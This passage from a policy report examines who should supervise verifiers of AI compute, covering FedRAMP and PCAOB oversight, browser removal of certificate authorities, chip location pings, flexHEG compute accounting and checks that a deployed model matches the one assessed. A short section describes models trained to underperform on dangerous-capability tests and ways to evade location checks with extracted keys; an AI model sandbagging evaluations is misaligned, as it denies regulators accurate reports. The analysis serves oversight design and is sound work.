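FedRAMP (2026) is stricter with its assessors. If A2LA finds a fault, the assessor has 75 days to correct it. After that, FedRAMP's public marketplace lists the firm as "In Remediation". An assessor whose accreditation lapses loses FedRAMP's recognition immediately. Assessors must also complete at least two assessments every two years, and FedRAMP treats work by unqualified staff as invalid.

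The conflict rule applies to each service separately, not to the cloud company as a whole. An assessor could therefore advise a company on its storage service while assessing its GPU service, and would have reason to keep the company happy. The company also chooses and pays the assessor.

FedRAMP tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", meaning requirements it has not put in writing. This protects providers from arbitrary demands, but it could let new weaknesses through. Researchers found the relay flaw in attested TLS long after most security standards were written, and an assessor who noticed it might have no specific rule to cite.

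### What happened to the auditors' regulator

The PCAOB can demand a firm's audit files, fine it or ban it from auditing listed companies. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It has no authority over SOC 2 reports, even those on listed neoclouds.

Inspection results are hard to interpret. The PCAOB reports how often an auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that this share fell from 20% of the Big Four audit firms' inspected audits in 2024 to 8% in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that random variation had a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing the improvement. The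 figures don't show whether the auditors did better work or the inspections changed.

Other results give some reason for doubt. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026) reports that regulators around the world found faults in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the PCAOB found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it selected.

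The board has also lost political support. It survived an attempt to abolish it, but Canadian Accountant reports a 9% cut to its budget. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) counts 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, while penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. Most of those cases came before the board's chair was forced out in July 2025. The new chair plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In November 2026 the board created five specialist enforcement units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*), so enforcement may recover.

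By law, the board may publish its inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm has not dealt with them within 12 months, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. This rewards firms that fix problems quickly, but the people relying on their audits may never hear about those problems. For a service that decides whether to release model weights, 12 months would be far too long.

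### How browsers removed three certificate authorities

When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. The browser accepts the certificate only if it trusts the certificate authority that signed it. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each decide which authorities to trust and can remove one through a software update.

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In July 2011, an intruder used its systems to create false certificates for Google and many other sites. Investigators counted at least 531. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not warn the public.

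The breach came to light in late August because Chrome had a built-in list of Google's real keys and warned a user in Iran. The main browser makers removed DigiNotar within about two weeks, and it went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government took control of DigiNotar's operations and had to replace the government's own certificates in a hurry. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give officials more time to do this.

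Symantec was much larger, with around 30% of valid certificates in 2015. That year, Google discovered that Symantec had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. Google made Symantec record new certificates in public logs, and in January 2017 an outside researcher found more improper certificates in those logs. Google concluded that Symantec had not properly supervised partners who could issue certificates in its name. Google put the number of doubtful certificates at 30,000 or more, while Symantec said only 127 were wrong.

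Removing Symantec at once would have broken a large part of the web. Google announced its first plan in March 2017 and finished the removal in October 2018. Symantec sold the business to its competitor DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates. Mozilla still postponed its last step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites had not switched.

In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, although there had been no known attack. Entrust had issued thousands of certificates that broke technical rules and had been slow to revoke them, and Google cited years of unfulfilled promises to improve. Existing certificates continued to work until they expired, so most users noticed nothing. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025.

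The browser makers could do this because they control what users' computers accept and don't need the authorities' fees. In the Symantec case, outsiders could also find bad certificates in public logs without Symantec's help. Most importantly, a website can get a new certificate from another authority within minutes, sometimes for free. The websites still had to replace their certificates, although they had done nothing wrong. Browser makers also have conflicts of interest, since Google runs a certificate authority.

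### When there is no second source

No accreditation body appears to supervise NVIDIA's verifier, or its control of the GPU keys and reference values.

The software that releases decryption keys is the closest equivalent to a browser. Whoever runs it can reject NVIDIA's verdicts, or a particular chip or firmware version. If a few such programs served most tenants, their developers could protect all those tenants by changing the default policy. Intel Trust Authority could do the same for its customers.

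But a threat to distrust NVIDIA entirely is not credible, because refusing all its verdicts would leave tenants with no confidential NVIDIA GPUs. Unlike a website's certificate, which can be replaced, a GPU's identity key is part of the chip. If a server with eight H100s is worth $320,000, as Barkr estimates, replacing 128 such servers would cost about $41 million, and many of the replacements would probably come from NVIDIA too.

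Relying parties could stop depending on NVIDIA for one role at a time, for example by running its verification software themselves. They could also ask NVIDIA to record each new reference value and revocation in a public log, where outsiders could spot suspicious changes. NVIDIA's keys have no substitute, though buyers could ask for a second key in future chips, certified by another organisation. That key wouldn't protect them from a back door in the chip's design.

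Concentration can also protect human auditors from removal. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the five largest accounting firms became four, and regulators have had reason to avoid losing another. If only four firms could examine both GPU clusters and TEEs, banning one would leave three. A supervisor would need to qualify spare firms in advance. It could also stop a firm from taking new clients while letting its existing reports remain valid until they expired, much as Google did with Entrust's certificates.

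### Who sees the evidence and who hears of a failure

A supervisor has to see the working papers as well as the finished report. But the papers from a compute audit may contain sensitive material, such as tenants' data or a plan of the locks and cameras. The supervisor could read the most sensitive records on site. It would be reasonable to publish information about verifiers, including withdrawn accreditations and failed re-tests, and to share findings about a provider with its customers in confidence.

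DigiNotar stayed silent for about six weeks. Certificate authorities must now revoke a certificate within 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as a stolen key. SOC 2 sets no such deadline for warning readers about a bad report. Even if an auditor warned the provider's tenants, the warning might not reach a hospital that bought tokens from one of them, because the auditor would not know the hospital existed. A public status list would solve this, especially if software checked it before releasing a key or sending data.

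### Whom a misled customer can sue

The provider is the easiest party for a tenant to sue, because the two have a contract. But the contract usually limits damages, and the provider may have no money left. A tenant may also recover little from an attestation service. Intel, for example, caps damages at $25,000.

Suing the provider's auditor is harder. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on false audited accounts. New York's highest court ruled that the lender could sue the auditors for fraud but not for ordinary negligence, because it was not their client. Many US states now let a limited group sue for negligence if the auditor knew that they would rely on the report. A tenant who received a SOC 2 report might belong to that group, but the tenant's own customers probably would not. A lender should ask the auditor for a letter confirming that it may rely on the report.

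Courts have sometimes held certifiers liable to people who weren't their clients. In France, they held TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier whose client made defective breast implants, liable to women who had received them. Courts tend to be more cautious about purely financial losses, the kind most tenants would suffer.

An auditor can also argue that the client deceived it. Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) reports that BDO, the auditor of the collapsed car-parts supplier First Brands, defended its work partly on these grounds. A provider that hid an interposer from inspectors would give its auditor a similar defence. Legal proceedings are also slow. The same article reports that EY's German firm was still in litigation over Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in 2020.

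### Europe's unfinished cloud certificate

The EU has a legal framework for supervising cloud certifiers but has not adopted a cloud certification scheme. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, drafts certification schemes and national authorities supervise the certifiers. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reported in January 2026 that the EU had adopted only one scheme, based on the Common Criteria, an older standard for testing the security of technology products.

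The cloud scheme, EUCS, stalled over whether a certificate should also show that a service is protected from foreign governments. *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025) explains that such requirements could make it harder for Europeans to use foreign clouds. Three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the European market, so this would affect most customers. Germany argued that foreign influence is a national security matter and that EU law does not let a certification scheme cover it (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2025, *Third-country influence in cloud certification scheme exceeds EU law, Germany says*). ENISA's last draft dates from March 2024, and Eurosmart's *European Cybersecurity certification scheme for Cloud Services and compatibility with EU regulations* describes it as on hold.

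In 2026 the European Commission proposed separating technical security from sovereignty. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) explains that the revised Cybersecurity Act would limit certification to technical risks and keep it voluntary unless another law made it compulsory. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would create separate levels of "sovereignty", mainly for public buyers, and says that work on EUCS "will resume". The separation makes sense for auditors because they can test whether one tenant can read another's data, but whether a foreign court could demand that data is a legal question.

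The second proposal is still going through the legislative process, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's November briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) argues that the sovereignty rules are more likely to preserve the current market than to change it. No neocloud can currently hold an EUCS certificate.

### Who should supervise compute verifiers

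A government agency could force verification firms to hand over their files and could punish them without worrying about losing their fees. It could also protect small tenants, who have no bargaining power. But EUCS shows how long governments can take to agree on a scheme, and the PCAOB shows how quickly an established supervisor can lose support. A new agency might still be writing its rules when the next generation of chips arrived. The US government could start sooner by adding a specialist AI category to FedRAMP's assessor system, although this would mainly help customers of services that the government also uses.

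An industry body would have the expertise and could change its rules quickly. Browser makers and certificate authorities already write shared rules in a joint forum, which works largely because each browser maker can remove an authority without asking the other members. In a body of neoclouds, auditors and chip makers, without a similarly independent party able to remove verifiers, each member would be reluctant to be strict with firms that will later judge it.

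Insurers lose money when a verifier is wrong, and could stop accepting a careless auditor's reports at the next renewal. They would also see the claims that followed each firm's audits, which no individual tenant can see. However, they would mostly punish mistakes that lead to losses they cover, and those losses seldom include stolen weights. An insurer might keep its list of rejected auditors private so that competitors could not use it.

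Large buyers are probably the best supervisors to start with. A large AI developer can name acceptable verifiers in its contracts, which gives it power similar to a browser maker's over certificate authorities. But some large buyers also provide compute, so they would be judging firms that audit them or their competitors. Buyers that depend on NVIDIA for scarce chips may hesitate to criticise its verifier. Jointly rejecting a firm could also raise questions under competition law, so buyers would need to publish their criteria and give firms a way to appeal.

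Buyers could begin by requiring verifiers to be accredited, choosing who carries out surprise re-tests, and publishing the results, which small tenants could then use for free. These steps would let buyers remove a bad auditor, because they could hire another, but not a chip maker whose keys nobody can replace. There is a stronger case for having a government agency supervise that kind of verifier, with the power to inspect it and compel disclosure.

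## When governments rely on private verifiers

Governments also need information they can get only from chips, auditors and inspectors. An export official wants to know where a shipment of GPUs ended up. A safety regulator may want to know what a data center was used to train, or which model a company released. When a company assures a government of such a fact, it makes a public claim, which differs from the commercial claims in earlier sections mainly in who suffers if it is false.

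### Claims that neither side wants checked

A tenant with a slow cluster loses money, so it has good reason to hire a strict tester. But public claims protect people outside the deal. Suppose a dealer promises the US government that its GPUs will stay in Malaysia and then sends them to China. The dealer and the final buyer both profit, and the supplier has made a sale. If any of them could choose the verification firm, they would have reason to choose a lenient one.

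Large buyers may be the best supervisors for commercial claims, but governments cannot rely on them for public ones. An AI developer that strictly protects its own weights may not care about an export rule, or may want to get around it. The government therefore has to choose the verification firm, set its fee and receive its reports directly, much as Gujarat's regulator had to stop factories from choosing their own auditors.

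The amount of smuggling suggests that the companies' own checks have not been enough. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into mainland China by the end of 2025. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing. US prosecutors are also looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of NVIDIA, helped smuggle NVIDIA's products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

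### Whether chips are where the licence says

An inspector can visit the site and compare the chips' serial numbers with the export licence. Hardware attestation would also expose empty cases and old chips with new labels. The visits need to be unannounced, because an operator that knows the date could bring chips back for the day.

A signed statement from a company is cheaper but much weaker evidence. A 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would have accepted periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States or by its subsidiaries, but a U.S. headquarters does not make a company independent of the exporter.

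The third method, a ping, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a computer at a known location. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. That rules out mainland China, which is over 2,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

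Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that this method is usually precise only to the level of a country, and that all it needs from the chip is reliable proof of its identity. Someone who extracted a GPU's identity key could answer from a computer in Singapore while the GPU was in China. The TEE.fail researchers extracted keys from processors, not from NVIDIA's GPUs, but their success suggests that a smuggler with physical control of the GPUs might eventually extract their keys too.

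Chips that don't respond are a more ordinary problem, since they may have either failed or been sold. At the failure rate of 9% a year mentioned earlier, about 900 GPUs would fail each year at an honest site with 10,000. A dishonest site could sell several hundred and report them as broken, unless an inspector asked to see the broken chips.

Cloud companies' own records are not a substitute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how ready various AI governance methods are, found that the large providers log the region that handled a request. These logs show where the request was admitted and routed, not where the chip was.

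Even perfect location data would not show who is using a GPU, because a customer in China can use one in Malaysia over the internet. A proposed US law, the Remote Access Security Act, would treat such access much like a physical export.

### What US law requires

The United States has no general rule in force requiring exporters to keep verifying where their chips are. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the government is not enforcing the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule, and officials withdrew a planned replacement from review in March 2026. The Commerce Department instead sets conditions in individual licences.

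This may soon change. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8. The Business Times reported the next day that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, is meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it works, smugglers could probably charge more for these chips, and location checks would matter more.

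The Chip Security Act has had broad support. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, as The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version from March 2026, which negotiators may since have changed:

- Within a year of enactment, Commerce must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. Inspections and pings both count, and Commerce decides which to require.
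- Within the same year, Commerce must issue a rule that requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there are signs of tampering.
- Commerce may keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, but does not have to.
- Commerce has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them.

Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. The evidence from Gujarat supports this objection. Rehman also notes that the first deadline was originally 180 days. If the bill becomes law this month on the March terms, basic checks might not become compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones not until about the end of 2030.

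The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible because NVIDIA's recent chips already have an identity key and can sign a reply.

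### Whether a data center ran a forbidden workload

Suppose governments agreed that nobody should train a model above a certain size. An operator can prove that it ran a particular job by showing the records, but to prove that it did not train such a model, it has to account for everything its chips did.

Petrie and colleagues propose new hardware for this, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything connected to it, and can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign anything.

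The guarantee processor signs a receipt for each piece of work, recording its inputs, its outputs and how much computation it used. Other guarantee processors can add up the receipts and sign a summary, such as "no model used more than the permitted amount", so the inspector doesn't need to see the details. In the next step, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, the operator shows that the receipts add up to all the computation the site could have done, leaving no capacity for a secret training run.

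Receipts would normally count arithmetic operations, but GPU-hours make the sums simpler. A site with 1,024 GPUs has 737,280 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the limit for training any one model is 200,000 GPU-hours, and the site produces these receipts:

| Receipts for the month | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving finished models | 430,000 |
| Training model A | 150,000 |
| Training model B | 90,000 |
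| Idle or switched off | 37,280 |
| Total | 707,280 |
| Capacity of the site | 737,280 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 |

The gap equals about 42 GPUs without receipts for the whole month. Even if the operator secretly spent all of that time on model A, the total would be 180,000 GPU-hours, so the site has still shown that it kept to the limit. It could not have shown this if the limit were 170,000.

The receipts also have to show what each job started from. If model B was trained from model A, the two jobs together used 240,000 GPU-hours and broke the limit. The guarantee processors would pass receipts along with each intermediate result, so an inspector could trace a model back to its random initial weights.

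An operator could still cheat by using a large model to write the training data for a new one, because the new model's receipts might not count the computation used to generate that data. Petrie and colleagues consider this problem open but probably solvable. Compute accounting also depends on the location checks, because it covers only the chips that the inspector knows about and would miss smuggled GPUs.

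No AI chip on sale has this hardware. Intel and AMD do not claim that their current protections withstand physical attacks, but a flexHEG would have to withstand a government that owned the chip and had years to work on it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure. If the devices could not summarise the receipts automatically, an inspector could read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they could remember.

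### Whether the deployed model is the one that was assessed

A regulator may approve a model after testing it for dangerous abilities, and the company may then release a different one. The tests for model substitution described earlier could help detect this, but they assume that the customer objects to the substitution. Here the customer may prefer the unapproved model, perhaps because it refuses fewer requests.

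The regulator needs a test report that identifies the exact weights by their hash, and evidence that the service is running weights with the same hash. Ansari found that cloud and AI companies already report test results, but that none of the companies studied signs them cryptographically, so readers have to trust the developer's own account.

A developer that knows the questions could also train its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Running the test inside protected hardware could prevent this by hiding the questions from the developer, while also hiding the weights from the tester. According to Petrie and colleagues, researchers have built a prototype with existing confidential computing technology.

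The hash that links the report to the live service changes whenever the developer adjusts the weights, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new assessment. The regulator would also have to cover the safety filters and standing instructions around the model, since a company could remove those without changing the weights.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates 20 methods that apply while a model is in use. The table shows those most relevant to the three claims.

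| Method | Rating | Rough time to deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the region that handled a request | Deployable | In use |
| Sorting workloads by which parts of a model are active | Near-term | 2 to 3 years |
| Monitoring the power that each request uses | Speculative | No estimate |
| Test reports from the developer | Deployable | In use |
| Test results that outsiders can verify cryptographically | Needs research | 5 to 10 years |
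| Hardware attestation of the model being served | Near-term | 2 to 3 years |
| A signed certificate for each answer | Needs research | 5 to 10 years |
| Cryptographic proof of each answer | Needs research | 5 to 10 years |

"Deployable" means that a major company has the underlying technology in production, not that a regulator could rely on it. The ratings are based on the products of four large companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon), so hardware attestation is rated only "near-term" even though smaller sellers such as Phala already offer it. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement. A second person re-rated seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating.

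Ansari judges 13 of the 20 methods adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but none adequate against a government that runs the service itself. Almost all of them depend on an honest operator, so 17 are plainly inadequate against such a government, and the other three, including hardware attestation, would help a little. A private verification firm can therefore do useful work at a site whose owner mostly cooperates. If the host government wants to cheat, the exporting country may have to rely on its own inspectors or refuse to sell the chips.

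### Alvarez & Marsal's proposed overseer

Alvarez & Marsal wants the US government to make independent oversight a standard part of large AI exports. An approved firm would help design the controls, monitor compliance continuously while the system runs, escalate serious problems and report to the government. The controls would cover six areas: the building and network, customers and what they do, staff, ownership and foreign influence, the supply chain, and monitoring. Very large or government-backed projects would get full oversight, and routine sales to trusted countries would get much less.

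The role already exists on a small scale. The US Commerce Department approved Alvarez & Marsal as the security consultant for a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university. The white paper cites this machine and the systems of the Abu Dhabi company G42 as evidence that its approach works. KAUST's machine ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026, which suggests that oversight did not make it slow but does not show whether the overseer would catch a diversion. Alvarez & Marsal acknowledges that both projects had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state and individually negotiated licences.

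The firm declares its interest. Besides its work for KAUST, it says it helped design G42's controls "while at another professional services firm", which presumably refers to members of its team. It stands to gain if the government requires such oversight more widely. It therefore leaves the rules for accreditation, conflicts of interest, market concentration and liability as open questions, and says its authors should have no privileged voice in settling them.

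The proposed role creates a conflict of interest, because a firm that helps to design the controls and then checks them is judging its own work. A conflict rule like FedRAMP's would split the role between two firms. To stop operators from choosing a lenient firm from those it has approved, Commerce could assign the firm itself and pay it from licence fees.

Liability is harder to settle than for a commercial audit. The chip maker, the installer, the operator, the overseer and the host government might each blame another for a diversion. Alvarez & Marsal says that new rules should divide the responsibility but does not say how. The people an export control protects have no contract with the overseer and could hardly prove how one missing shipment harmed them. The government would therefore probably have to punish a careless report itself, with a fine or a ban.

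### Cost, secrecy and control

Alvarez & Marsal expects a typical large project starting from nothing to take 12 to 36 months to reach operation at scale with verified controls. It puts the cost at a single-digit percentage of the project's total, or $10 million to $90 million for a $1 billion project. The main bottleneck is a shortage of people who understand export law, AI security and cloud systems. Some buyers might turn to Huawei instead. Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that the checks would pay for themselves, and the bill's original text, published by the House Select Committee on China, suggests that the checks could lead to larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

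Checking how tenants use computers conflicts with keeping their work secret. An overseer who reads requests and answers may break promises to tenants or data protection law. Confidential computing would protect tenants, but it would also hide forbidden workloads. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would ease this conflict by revealing only a summary. A chip could also delay its replies to location pings so that they confirm only which country it is in.

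Host governments also have reason to worry about how much control they give up. On June 12, 2026, a US export control order required Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. China objects to the new chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

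A mechanism for checking chips could become a way to switch them off. A chip's owner can block a shutdown command, so a reliable off switch needs a licence that expires unless an authority renews it. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the Chip Security Act's sponsor has described a future in which chips need such licences, although the bill does not require them. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets the rules for such chips could control their use very easily. They suggest requiring several governments to approve each licence, or building chips that can prove what they did but cannot be forced to update. A verifier could still refuse evidence from a chip with outdated firmware.

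Chip makers would gain power too. If NVIDIA ran the location service, it would know where its customers' chips were, including those of cloud companies that design rival chips. It would also be reporting on its own sales, and could lose a customer each time it reported a diversion. Commerce could avoid both problems by having another organisation send the pings and keep the records, with NVIDIA supplying only the certificates that prove each chip's identity.
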